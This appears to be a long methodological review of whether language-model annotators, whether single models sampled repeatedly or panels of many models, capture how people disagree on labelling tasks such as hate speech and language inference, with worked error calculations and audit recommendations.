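Best-of-N did no better than a single prediction, although Ruiz and colleagues had hoped it would outperform averaging and voting. In this method, a second model marks each step of the reasoning behind every answer as great, okay or bad, and selects the answer with the largest proportion of great steps. Its error was 1.01 on sarcasm and 0.26 on irony. Always choosing the closest of the ten soft labels would have reduced the error from 1.00 to 0.51 on sarcasm and from 0.26 to 0.11 on irony.

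The same procedure raised the rate of correct answers by 14% and 18% on two sets of mathematics problems, so the method itself was sound. Ruiz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. On the annotation tasks, Qwen often summarized its reasoning in vague steps, such as assigning probabilities "based on the analysis", which would fit any item and gave the judge little to assess. Both models also wrote only about a tenth as much on annotation as on competition mathematics. The researchers suspect that both problems come from training that rewards reasoning about mathematics and code but not about different interpretations.

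One of their published transcripts suggests a further difficulty, which is that the same argument can support several different percentages. In it, Qwen predicts sarcasm ratings for a reply that scolds a friend for wanting to quit his job and travel with a woman he has just met. Its output describes the reply throughout as blunt criticism, so most people will choose the lowest rating, but it gives 70%, 80% and 90% as possible figures for that rating before ending on 70%. A judge who assesses the argument cannot tell which of these figures is closest to the share of people who chose the lowest rating.

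Averaging doesn't require anyone to choose among such figures. It achieved 46% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought on the fifth of paraphrase items where the ten predictions differed most, and 9% where they differed least.

### How far to trust a stated percentage

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for relying on a model's estimates. They used 120 online comments, each labeled toxic or not by at least 50 US crowdworkers from a given group. They asked language models, for example, what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with small random samples of the women's labels. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

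This is useful when a project can afford only one or two annotators per item, but it is a modest standard. If a share *p* of a group would call a post toxic, estimating *p* by averaging the labels of *k* random members gives an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. For a 60/40 split, that is 0.08 with three labels and 0.048 with five, or typical errors of about 28 and 22 percentage points. The errors are smaller on posts that divide people less.

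Amin and colleagues also explain why asking the same model again helps so little. The expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates is

$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here μ is the average error of the estimates (their bias), *V* is how much they vary, and γ is the correlation between their deviations. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows. One model's estimates vary little, so most of its error is bias, which averaging does not reduce. People's guesses about a group vary much more, so averaging several of them helps at first.

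Turning on a model's reasoning sometimes increased the bias. The reasoning tended to shift from estimating how many people would find a comment toxic to judging whether it met a definition of toxicity. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning similarly centered on annotation guidelines in the tests by Ni and colleagues.

The models in the toxicity study also did better than people who guessed how a group would judge a comment. Meister and colleagues found something similar on the US polls and book ratings, where GPT-4's stated percentages had an average distance of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for human guesses. They were unimpressed because nobody would base a survey on participants' guesses about other people. A model can do better than a human guesser and still be a poor substitute for asking enough members of the group.

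Accuracy also depends on the group. Amin and colleagues tested one model on increasingly specific groups, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women, and its error rose at each step. The error was also generally higher for smaller racial groups. People were significantly better than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people would judge a comment differently.

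Some estimates are stereotypes. When Meister and colleagues had models answer as Democrats about how likely they were to read a book, the models gave "very unlikely" an average probability of 13%, but 33% of real Democrats' ratings were "very unlikely". The models gave "very likely" 25%, compared with 12% of the real ratings. Showing the models real results for five similar questions reduced the gap considerably.

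If the prompt names no group, the percentages may describe some populations better than others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares models' stated distributions with answers to the World Values Survey, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Naming the group can help. GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.83 to 0.90 when the prompt asked it to answer as someone from China.

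High scores can be misleading too, because stated distributions tend to be too flat. A follow-up paper, *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), measured the spread of answers on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (equal shares). Across six models and three survey datasets, the average was 0.75 for people's answers, 0.85 for the models' stated percentages and 0.32 for their token probabilities. Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions for how well one model matched its answers, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, apparently because Mongolians' answers were spread almost equally over the options. In annotation, the same tendency would make items that annotators mostly agree on look more contested than they are.

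Stated percentages can also conflict with the label that the same model gives. When the three researchers asked models to answer for a particular country, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the model's own most likely answer on 37% of questions. Neither was clearly better at identifying people's most popular answer. The researchers propose blending the two distributions so that the top answers usually match, but the blend was further from people's answers than the stated percentages alone (an average total variation distance of 0.338, compared with 0.288). A developer who takes the label from a vote and the percentages from a separate prompt could therefore label a post "hateful" while recording an estimate that only 40% of people would call it that.

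## Language inference: from one model's samples to a panel of 32 models

A developer can ask a panel of different models for one label each instead of sampling one model repeatedly. The labels can then vary between models, as human labels vary between people, and not just between samples from the same model. To check whether a panel divides the way people do, researchers need items with many human labels, and natural language inference has thousands of them.

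### A hundred labels per item

As in the museum example, annotators label each pair of premise and hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In an example from a talk at the Lamarr Institute (2025), someone steps across a threshold and Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head". The hypothesis, that Tommy hurt his head, follows if "his" refers to Tommy but not if it refers to someone else.

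Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items and called the result ChaosNLI. It has three parts:

- **SNLI** (1,514 items) uses image captions as premises. As *SHALA-LLM* (2026) explains, the original writers saw a caption and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.
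- **MNLI** (1,599 items) uses a wider range of written and spoken text.
- **αNLI** (1,532 items) gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between them.

For SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so these two parts contain more disagreement than the datasets they came from. The αNLI part is the complete development set.

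A hundred labels give a much better estimate of a split than the three to five in most datasets. With a hundred, the typical error on a 60/40 split is about 5 percentage points. The extra labels also produced a majority that differed from the original label on 22% of items (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023, *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*).

### Five hundred samples from one model

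In an early test, Lee and colleagues used ChaosNLI to check whether repeated sampling from a model could stand in for a group of annotators. They treated each query as analogous to asking an individual annotator, although the same model gave every answer. For several models, including Google's Flan-T5, they drew up to 500 answers per item and shuffled the order of the options. For GPT-3 and Stable Vicuna, they instead used the probability the model gave each option.

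The table shows the total variation distance from people, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | αNLI | SNLI | MNLI | 100 most contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL, sampled | 0.154 | 0.289 | 0.293 | 0.362 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), probabilities | 0.249 | 0.374 | 0.402 | 0.494 |
| Stable Vicuna, probabilities | 0.368 | 0.451 | 0.342 | 0.240 |

With 500 samples, chance alone would shift a 60% share by only about 2 percentage points. Flan-T5's errors were far larger, so drawing more samples would not have helped.

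Flan-T5 and GPT-3 did worst on the most contested items. Lee and colleagues write that every model's distance from people rose on these items, but their scores show that Stable Vicuna's did not. It was the least accurate of the three models overall but came closest to people on the contested items, which Lee and colleagues call a coincidence. Stable Vicuna was uncertain about most items, and this helps when people are almost evenly divided, just as a constant guess of 50% did on closely split hate-speech posts.

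GPT-3 had the opposite problem. On most items its entropy was below 0.1, which means it put about 98% or more of its probability on one label. The entropy of people's labels on SNLI and MNLI items was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. Lee and colleagues also found no visible relationship between how divided a model was on an item and how divided people were. These models are long outdated, but the test shows that even 500 samples per item may not reveal which items people disagree about.

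### Changing the settings, the size or the model

*Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting more varied answers: changing one model's generation settings, using models of different sizes from the same family, and pooling answers from distinct models. Each model received the exact instructions given to human annotators, and the researchers treated each answer as a participant.

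Their results are more encouraging than those of Lee and colleagues, since combinations of models could produce label distributions similar to people's. But the models also made idiosyncratic judgements and disagreed in patterns of their own. A similar mix of labels doesn't guarantee disagreement over the same items. For example, if people split evenly between entailment and neutral on the Tommy sentence and all chose entailment for a second item, a panel that all chose entailment for the Tommy sentence and split evenly on the second item would produce the same overall mix of labels.

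The models' explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can help generate diverse annotations but should not simply replace annotators when a dataset has to represent real differences in human judgement.

### Measuring a panel in human labels

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) work out how many people it would take to estimate the human split as accurately as a panel of 32 models does. The models come from ten developers and include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each model gave a one-word answer at temperature 0 to 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI.

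For item *i*, let $h_i$ be the list of human shares, such as 60% entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction, and let $\bar{p}_i$ be the shares of models choosing each label. The panel's error is the squared distance between the two lists, averaged over the *n* items:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \bar{p}_i - h_i \rVert^2$$

The squared distance is found by squaring the gap for each label and adding the results. Now suppose that the developer instead draws *m* human labels at random for each item. The expected error of their shares is

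$$\frac{J}{m}, \qquad J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(1 - \lVert h_i \rVert^2\right)$$

Here *J* is the expected error of a single human label. Averaging *m* independent labels divides it by *m*. Setting *J*/*m* equal to *E* and solving for *m* gives the panel's effective size:

$$m = \frac{J}{E}$$

The lake post has a 60/40 split, so *J* is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. The table gives *J* for different possible splits among 32 models.

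| Models answering "hateful" | Error | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 32 (100%) | 0.32 | 1.5 people |
| 29 of 32 (91%) | 0.19 | 2.6 people |
| 24 of 32 (75%) | 0.045 | 10.7 people |

Even a unanimous panel has an effective size of more than one person here, because a randomly chosen person gives the minority label 40% of the time. If a share *p* of people choose the majority label on a two-label item, a panel that always gives that label has an effective size of *p*/(1 − *p*) people. That is 1.5 people on a 60/40 split and 4 on an 80/20 split. A panel can therefore have an effective size of three or four without capturing any disagreement.

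Li and colleagues report the following results. The values of *J* follow from their errors and effective sizes.

| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the 32 models (*E*) | 0.197 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Expected error of one human label (*J*) | 0.454 | 0.340 | 0.166 |
| Effective size (*J*/*E*) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Projected effective size with unlimited models | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The 32 models estimated the human shares about as accurately as two to four randomly chosen people would. Doubling the panel to 64 would raise its effective size by only about 0.04 to 0.12. This projection applies only if the added models resemble the present ones, so adding a different kind of model might still improve the estimates.

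The human shares also come from a sample, but with 100 labels per item, sampling adds an error of only about *J*/100. On MNLI this is less than 0.005, compared with the panel's 0.197.

The result was worse on a task closer to hate speech. Li and colleagues tested a different set of 32 models on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, with a median of 67 human labels per comment. That panel's effective size was 1.5.

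### Why shared errors set a floor

Adding human annotators keeps reducing the error because each new label is an independent draw. Models tend to deviate from the human label proportions in the same direction, and averaging cannot cancel this common error.

Let ω be the average squared error of one model on its own, and let *c* be the average product of two different models' errors. If the models' errors were unrelated and balanced around the human shares, *c* would be zero. Squaring the average of *m* errors produces *m*² products. In *m* of these, a model's error is multiplied by itself, and in the other *m*(*m* − 1), it is multiplied by another model's. The expected error of *m* models drawn at random from the panel is therefore

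$$E_m = \frac{m\omega + m(m-1)c}{m^2} = c + \frac{\omega - c}{m}$$

The last term shrinks as the panel grows, but *c* remains. The published MNLI figures imply that ω is about 0.434 and *c* about 0.189, which gives these results:

| Models | Expected error | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 + 0.245 = 0.434 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.189 + 0.122 = 0.312 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.189 + 0.049 = 0.238 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.189 + 0.024 = 0.214 | 2.1 |
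| 32 | 0.189 + 0.008 = 0.197 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.189 | 2.4 |

If each model had been just as inaccurate but *c* had been zero, the panel of 32 would have had an error of about 0.014, making it equivalent to about 33 people.

Some of this shared error probably comes from the prompt, which asked for the relationship between the two sentences in one word. It didn't ask for the answer of one annotator among many, so models that knew the majority label would give it. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for this. The models' errors were more concentrated in one direction than those of randomly drawn human labels. An artificial judge that always returns the most common human label showed 77% of the models' average excess concentration on MNLI and 99% on SNLI. A panel prompted to imitate individual annotators might do better, but this experiment doesn't test that.

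Choosing the models carefully helped more than adding more of them. The five most accurate models on MNLI made many of the same errors and had an effective size of 2.1. Li and colleagues replaced two of them, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-plus, with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 18th and 24th for accuracy. The effective size rose to about 2.5, higher than for all 32 models together, and the panel's majority vote became slightly more accurate. Because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, the improvement might be smaller on new items.

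Simply choosing models from different companies is less reliable. Li and colleagues compared random nine-model panels with panels limited to one model per company. The limited panels' errors were slightly more varied on SNLI and αNLI, but no more varied on MNLI.

A panel whose models make varied errors can also misestimate how people divide. By a measure of variety, the full panels were equivalent to 4.2 people on MNLI and 6.5 on the other two tasks, well above their effective sizes for estimating the human shares. Li and colleagues explain the difference with two invented panels of four models, labelling items on which people split evenly. The two panels' errors are equally varied by this measure, but only one panel's errors cancel exactly and reproduce the 50/50 split. A developer who wants to know how people divide should therefore measure the panel's distance from human labels and not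 rely on its diversity.

### What remains after a majority vote

All the effective sizes for estimating human shares use the proportion of models that chose each label, which a majority vote discards. If 24 of 32 models call the lake post hateful, the 24-to-8 split estimates the human shares as well as a sample of 10.7 people would, but the majority label "hateful" alone does only as well as 1.5 people. If most of the models had chosen the label that a minority of people chose, the majority label would do only as well as 0.67 of a person.

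The vote didn't improve accuracy much in return. The panel's majority matched the most common human label on 68.6% of MNLI items, 86.5% of SNLI items and 93.0% of αNLI items. The best single model scored 72.0%, 85.3% and 93.5%, so voting beat it only on SNLI. Still, the vote beat the average model on all three tasks, and a developer would not know in advance which model was best.

### Models and people divided over the same texts

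*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives a more favourable account of panels. The three researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a passage concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts per study. They labelled every text themselves without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen models labelled the same texts using the same instructions.

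The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In the seven studies where people agreed more, their average α was 0.61, and agreement between people and models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B. In the other seven studies, people's average α was 0.28, and their agreement with the same 12 models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues call people and recent models "observationally equivalent" because a model agrees with a person about as well as another person does.

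They then checked whether the models disagreed on the same texts as people did. If a share *p* of the 13 models answers "yes", their disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice the measure that Davani and colleagues use, so an even split scores 0.5.

| Average disagreement among 13 models | All three people agreed | People split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
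| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided people as on texts that did not. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues had two or three political scientists label the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The political scientists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second. In a larger test covering all 14 studies, online workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models.

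Majority voting also increased agreement. On average, α with individual people was 0.07 higher for the majority label of the 13 models than for a single model. Using the majority label of the three people raised agreement with individual models by 0.08. Nakamura and colleagues warn that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels, because a majority vote may override a minority reading that is just as defensible.

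Much of the disagreement in these studies may come from unclear instructions. People agreed no better than chance on whether passages from parliamentary speeches used emotive rhetoric, partly because the instructions didn't make clear whether routine thanks and praise counted. In another study, clearer rules raised agreement among the three human annotators (α) from 0.27 to 0.64 and also helped most of the recent models. The findings may apply less well to hate speech, where people can understand the same rule and still disagree because of their values.

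### Finding a split without measuring it

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Nakamura and colleagues mainly compare one model with one person, and the figures from Li and colleagues also show that a single model does about as well as a single person. Applying the same calculation to those figures for each task, one model is worth about 1.0 human label on MNLI, 1.3 on SNLI and 1.2 on αNLI. Models fall behind people in larger groups because 32 models make many of the same errors, while 32 people label independently.

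A panel's split can also show that people disagree about a text without showing in what proportion. When three people split two to one, their score on the disagreement measure is 0.44. The models averaged about 0.25 on those texts, which is close to a split of 11 models to 2. If a panel split 11 to 2 on the lake post and 13 to 0 on an obvious slur, a developer could use the difference to choose which post to send to people. But recording the lake post as 85% hateful would be a mistake, since only 60% of the annotators called it hateful.

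The political science data cannot show how large this gap usually is, because three people are too few to estimate a population's split. Even if 85% of a population would answer "yes", three randomly chosen people would split two to one about 38% of the time. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item, which is enough to test the proportions, and the panel's proportions there were poor.

Repeated answers from a single model sometimes flag the same texts, but this depends heavily on the model. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on every text at temperature 1 and counted how many texts received more than one label from the same model.

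| Model | Texts people agreed on | Texts that split people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The difference was statistically significant for the first three models, but not for Mistral, Gemma or the other two. Even with GPT-OSS, the best of the seven at detecting disagreement, the most common result on texts that divided people was ten identical answers. Qwen's label changed six times as often on those texts as on the others, but it still stayed the same on 94% of them.

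A panel of different models can also fail to show disagreement among annotators. In the tests by Li and colleagues, none of the 32 models chose the most common human label on 38 MNLI items, 8 SNLI items and 4 αNLI items. αNLI has only two options, so all 32 models must have given the same answer on those four items, and a developer looking for disagreement within the panel would have found none.

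## Annotation pipelines that treat agreement between samples as confidence

Developers who cannot pay people to label every item often use a model's agreement with itself to decide which items people will label. They ask the model for the same label several times, accept the most common answer if the samples agree, and send the item to a person if they don't. This saves a lot of work if the samples disagree on the items that need a person. But even when agreement predicts label errors fairly well, the model can still answer consistently on most of the items that people disagree about.

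### Seven answers to the same prompt

*Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) was an early, large-scale test of the idea. The researchers used GPT-4, now long outdated, to repeat 27 labelling tasks from 11 social science datasets, such as deciding whether a speech in Congress was about immigration. GPT-4 labelled each text at least seven times with the same instructions and a temperature of 0.6. The researchers kept the most common label and used its share of the votes as a consistency score, so six matching answers out of seven gave a score of 0.86.

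All the answers matched for 85.1% of the texts. Accuracy on those texts was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the rest, so the researchers suggested that people review labels with a score below 1.

Such a review would probably miss most of the errors. Average accuracy across the 27 tasks was 85.5%. If that figure also holds for the pooled texts, GPT-4 was right on about 88% of the texts with a perfect score and 69% of the others. Out of 1,000 texts, a reviewer would read 149 and find about 46 errors, but miss about 99 in the rest.

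Pangakis and colleagues' main advice was to have at least two experts label between 250 and 1,250 texts for every new task, rather than rely on the score alone, because GPT-4's performance varied so much. On nine of the 27 tasks, GPT-4 missed at least half of the texts that belonged in a category, or more than half of the texts it put in the category didn't belong there, or both.

Accuracy was measured against the single label that each original study had settled on. One dataset contained Gab posts labelled for hate speech and fear speech, which annotators often disagree about. High agreement between samples on such a post predicts that GPT-4 chose the recorded label, but does not show how many people would have chosen a different one.

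### Three lines of reasoning about one sentence

Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, built a pipeline that finds sentences in political speeches that a fact-checker could verify. They replaced repeated sampling with three different prompts:

1. GPT-4 says directly whether the sentence contains verifiable information. This counts as one vote.
2. GPT-4 separates fact from opinion, extracts the factual part and reasons about whether anyone could verify it. This also counts as one vote.
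3. GPT-4 argues that the sentence is verifiable and then that it isn't. It judges the two arguments twice, in opposite orders, because models tend to favour an argument for its position. Each judgement counts as half a vote.

The pipeline labels a sentence a factual claim if it gets more than 1.5 votes out of three. It accepts the label without review if the total is zero or three, and people label the rest.

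The researchers tested this on 816 sentences from speeches given in 2022. Two experts had labelled each sentence independently, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one label.

| GPT-4's votes | Sentences | GPT-4's accuracy | Experts' average accuracy before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 398 | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Divided | 418 | 74.6% | 90.8% |

Using different prompts gave a much better signal. When Ni and colleagues instead sampled 11 chains of thought from the first prompt, GPT-4 was unanimous on 58% of the sentences but only 84% accurate on them. However, the second and third prompts used about 6.5 and 8.5 times as many tokens as the first, so the whole procedure used about 16 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

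The number of times the experts disagreed can also be estimated from their accuracy. With only two possible labels, each disagreement leaves exactly one expert wrong. If their discussions changed only the labels on which they differed, the published percentages imply 41 disagreements among the 398 sentences on which GPT-4's votes agreed, and 77 among the 418 on which its votes were split. Sending the split-vote sentences to people would therefore have found 77 of the 118 disagreements, or 65%, by reviewing 51% of the sentences. A random selection of the same size would have found about 51% of the disagreements.

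GPT-4 gave the wrong final label for only six of those 398 sentences, so it was right on at least 35 of the 41 on which the experts had initially disagreed. Agreement between its samples predicted the labels the experts settled on after discussion, but it poorly predicted which sentences they needed to discuss.

That matters little for this task. "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" might express a feeling or make a claim that university rankings could check. The guidelines count it as verifiable, and a fact-checking team needs a single rule for such cases. The method becomes a problem when developers apply it to tasks where no rule settles the matter. Jingwei Ni also led the later comparison of sampled votes with stated percentages, in which Ni and colleagues list both this pipeline and the 2023 one among those that call for extra caution.

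### What a unanimous vote can mean

Developers use agreement between samples to stand for three different quantities:

- **The stability of the model's answer.** This is how often the model gives the same label when someone repeats the prompt. The vote share estimates it directly.
- **The probability that the label matches the majority.** Estimating this takes many items with known majority labels.
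- **The share of people who agree with the label.** Estimating this takes several human labels for the item itself.

In this invented example, a model gives the same label 11 times to each of three posts:

| Post | Model's votes for "hateful" | People who choose "hateful" | Model matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat against refugees | 11 of 11 | 100% | Yes |
| The lake post | 11 of 11 | 60% | Yes |
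| A parody of a racist politician | 11 of 11 | 30% | No |

The model's answers are equally stable for all three posts. Over many posts like these, a developer might learn that unanimous labels match the majority two times in three, but could not use the votes to tell the threat from the lake post.

Calibrating against majority labels doesn't help, because full confidence in the majority label counts as perfectly calibrated even on the 60/40 item that Ni and colleagues describe. On 100 such posts, a model that chose the majority label and reported 60% confidence, the share of people who chose that label, would have a calibration error of 40 percentage points, because its answer would be scored as correct every time. A developer who adjusts confidence scores to fit majority labels would therefore move them away from the human split.

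Scoring the model against the label of one randomly chosen annotator removes this conflict, since 60% is then the calibrated confidence. But calibration is an average over items. If half the posts in a dataset split annotators 60/40 and everyone agrees on the other half, a model that reports 80% confidence for every post is perfectly calibrated but identifies none of the contested ones.

### Stable answers that are wrong

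Repeating one prompt doesn't fully measure how stable an answer is, because the answer may also depend on the prompt's wording. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for each of two tasks and ran them at temperature 0. One task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the wording, and two wordings produced the same label 71% of the time on average.

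Voting over ten prompt wordings raised the average agreement between the resulting labels to about 95% and improved accuracy by roughly 9%, at ten times the running cost. Part of the gain in agreement may come from overlap between the prompt sets, because two sets of ten drawn at random from the same 20 wordings share five on average.

The other task was to rate the truthfulness of political statements on a six-step scale. The models chose exactly the right category only about 30% of the time, and prompt wording made little difference to their accuracy. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency", which is slightly too strong because pairs of wordings produced the same category only 46% to 71% of the time. Still, a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most wordings produce, and Liu advises researchers to treat agreement across prompts as a measure of stability, not validity.

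A vote over repeated samples has the same weakness. Voting made two small models less accurate on most of the science questions that Bahuguna tested. This "backfire" isn't visible in the average. Qwen's average accuracy rose from 34% with one sample to 37% with 64, because accuracy rose by as much as 66 percentage points on a few questions and fell slightly on most.

High agreement between samples did not make answers reliable when Bahuguna tested it as a safeguard. The rule drew eight samples, accepted an answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It used about a third fewer samples than always voting over 64, but accuracy was practically the same. Where at least three quarters of all the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama did no better on these questions than on those where fewer than half of its samples agreed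 (30.4%). The first version of the paper attributed the failure to the models' confidence not tracking correctness. Later versions withdraw that explanation and leave the cause open.

Both models are small and did poorly on the questions, with Llama barely above chance, so these rates won't apply to most labelling tasks. Larger models show a milder form of the problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. In every comparison, answers with more agreement were more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak. On the same science test, the largest model's samples agreed more than the middle model's, but its answers were no more accurate. When at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

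In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions that the models mostly answered correctly. They varied each question, for example by rewording it, translating it or shuffling the options, and scored how consistent the answers were. The table uses a consistency cut-off of 0.8, which is usual for such filters.

| Answers | Share of all answers | Error rate | Share of all errors |
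|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of at least 0.8 | 89.7% | 5.8% | 60% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 10.3% | 33.7% | 40% |

Inconsistent answers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong, so it makes sense to review them first. But the filter would accept most of the wrong answers. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so drawing more samples would not have exposed the mistake.

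### Agreement as a flag for contested posts

All of these questions have an answer key. With a contested post, the model's answer may be one of several defensible readings rather than a mistake, so there is even less reason to expect its answers to vary.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether agreement between samples could flag posts on which annotators disagree. They tried to identify the quarter with the most disagreement among 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset that preserves individual labels. One signal was the agreement among ten samples from GPT-5.4-Nano at temperature 0.7. Another came from prompting the same model as five moderators with different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression.

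| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence in its own label | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Votes of the five moderators | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Votes of the five moderators and the similarity of their reasons | 0.72 | 0.59 |

AUROC is the probability that a post from the most contested quarter gets a higher score than one from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 is higher when a signal finds more of the contested posts and flags fewer of the others. Flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.40, so the 0.49 for repeated sampling is only a small improvement.

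When the researchers gave all five moderators the same prompt and varied only the random sampling, the best method's F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50. As in the fact-checking pipeline, asking the question in different ways worked better than repeating it.

The best method also has problems. The five moderators split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so sending every split to people would save little work. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions where the moderators agree for similar reasons. That happened on only 41 posts, and human disagreement on them averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 on the 197 posts where the moderators agreed for different reasons. Forty-one posts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to leave such posts unreviewed.

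The low score for stated confidence isn't evidence against stated distributions, because a model's confidence in its own label is different from its estimate of how people would divide.

A model's token probabilities may also help show where annotators agree. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that in a hate-speech dataset, for every model tested, human agreement was highest on the texts where the model concentrated its probability most heavily on one label. The pattern was less consistent at intermediate levels of concentration, so developers have no obvious cut-off for deciding which texts to review.

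### An audit of 1,000 posts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 posts, of which 200 are contested, and samples a model 11 times on each. These figures are invented:

| | Contested | Not contested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unanimous | 150 | 700 | 850 |
| Model divided | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If people review only the 150 posts on which the model was divided, they find 50 of the 200 contested ones, a recall of 25%. This is better than chance, since 150 posts chosen at random would include only about 30 contested ones. But the other 150 contested posts enter the dataset looking as settled as posts that contain an obvious slur. Checking the labels for accuracy might not reveal this, because the model could match the annotators' majority on every one of them.

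To fill in the first row of the table, the developer has to ask people about posts on which the model was unanimous, and some current pipelines omit this step. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), three models judged whether companies' reports complied with accounting standards. The researchers sent the 8,839 items on which the models disagreed to human reviewers and excluded the 11,161 unanimous ones. This focuses human effort on the harder cases, but the human labels can't show how often people would dispute a unanimous verdict.

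*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models find mistakes in reasoning about audio, did check. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 200 items on which two models had fully agreed. The reviewers agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions and more than 85% of error types. Full agreement between the models was therefore a good sign that people would agree on where a mistake was, and a somewhat weaker sign that they would agree on its type.

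### A defensible procedure

**The choice between a majority label and a distribution depends on the task.** A majority label is enough when a written rule defines the answer and users of the data will act on one label, as in fact-checking, accounting compliance and enforcing a platform's content policy. Agreement between samples is then a reasonable way to prioritize review, as long as people also check some unanimous items for errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend this check before trusting such a filter in a new field. If the rule is too broad, Pangakis and colleagues suggest dividing it, for example by labelling threats, slurs and stereotypes separately instead of "hate speech". A distribution is needed to estimate how many people object to a post, compare the views of different groups, or train another model that should reflect the disagreement.

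**Collect several human labels on an audit sample.** The sample must include unanimous items. Nakamura and colleagues similarly propose that people label a small random sample and clarify the instructions before using disagreement within a panel to choose further texts. The developer also has to define "contested" and gather enough labels to detect it. The table shows how often three possible rules would count a post as contested, depending on how the population divides:

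| Annotators per post | Rule | Population divided 60/40 | Population divided 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least one dissenter | 72% | 14% |
| 5 | At least two dissenters | 58% | 2% |
| 10 | At least three dissenters | 82% | 1% |

Using three annotators per post is cheap, but it will misclassify many posts as contested when nearly everyone would agree on them. Later review also needs several labels per post, because if one person replaces the model's label on a contested post with their own, the dataset still records a single view.

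**Measure the recall of contested items.** Let $N_d$ and $N_u$ be the numbers of items on which the model was divided and unanimous, and let $c_d$ and $c_u$ be the shares of each group that the audit finds to be contested. The estimated recall is

$$R = \frac{N_d\,c_d}{N_d\,c_d + N_u\,c_u}$$

Suppose ten people label 50 of the divided posts and 100 of the unanimous ones, and find 17 and 18 contested posts respectively. The estimate is

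$$R = \frac{150 \times 0.34}{150 \times 0.34 + 850 \times 0.18} = \frac{51}{204} = 25\%$$

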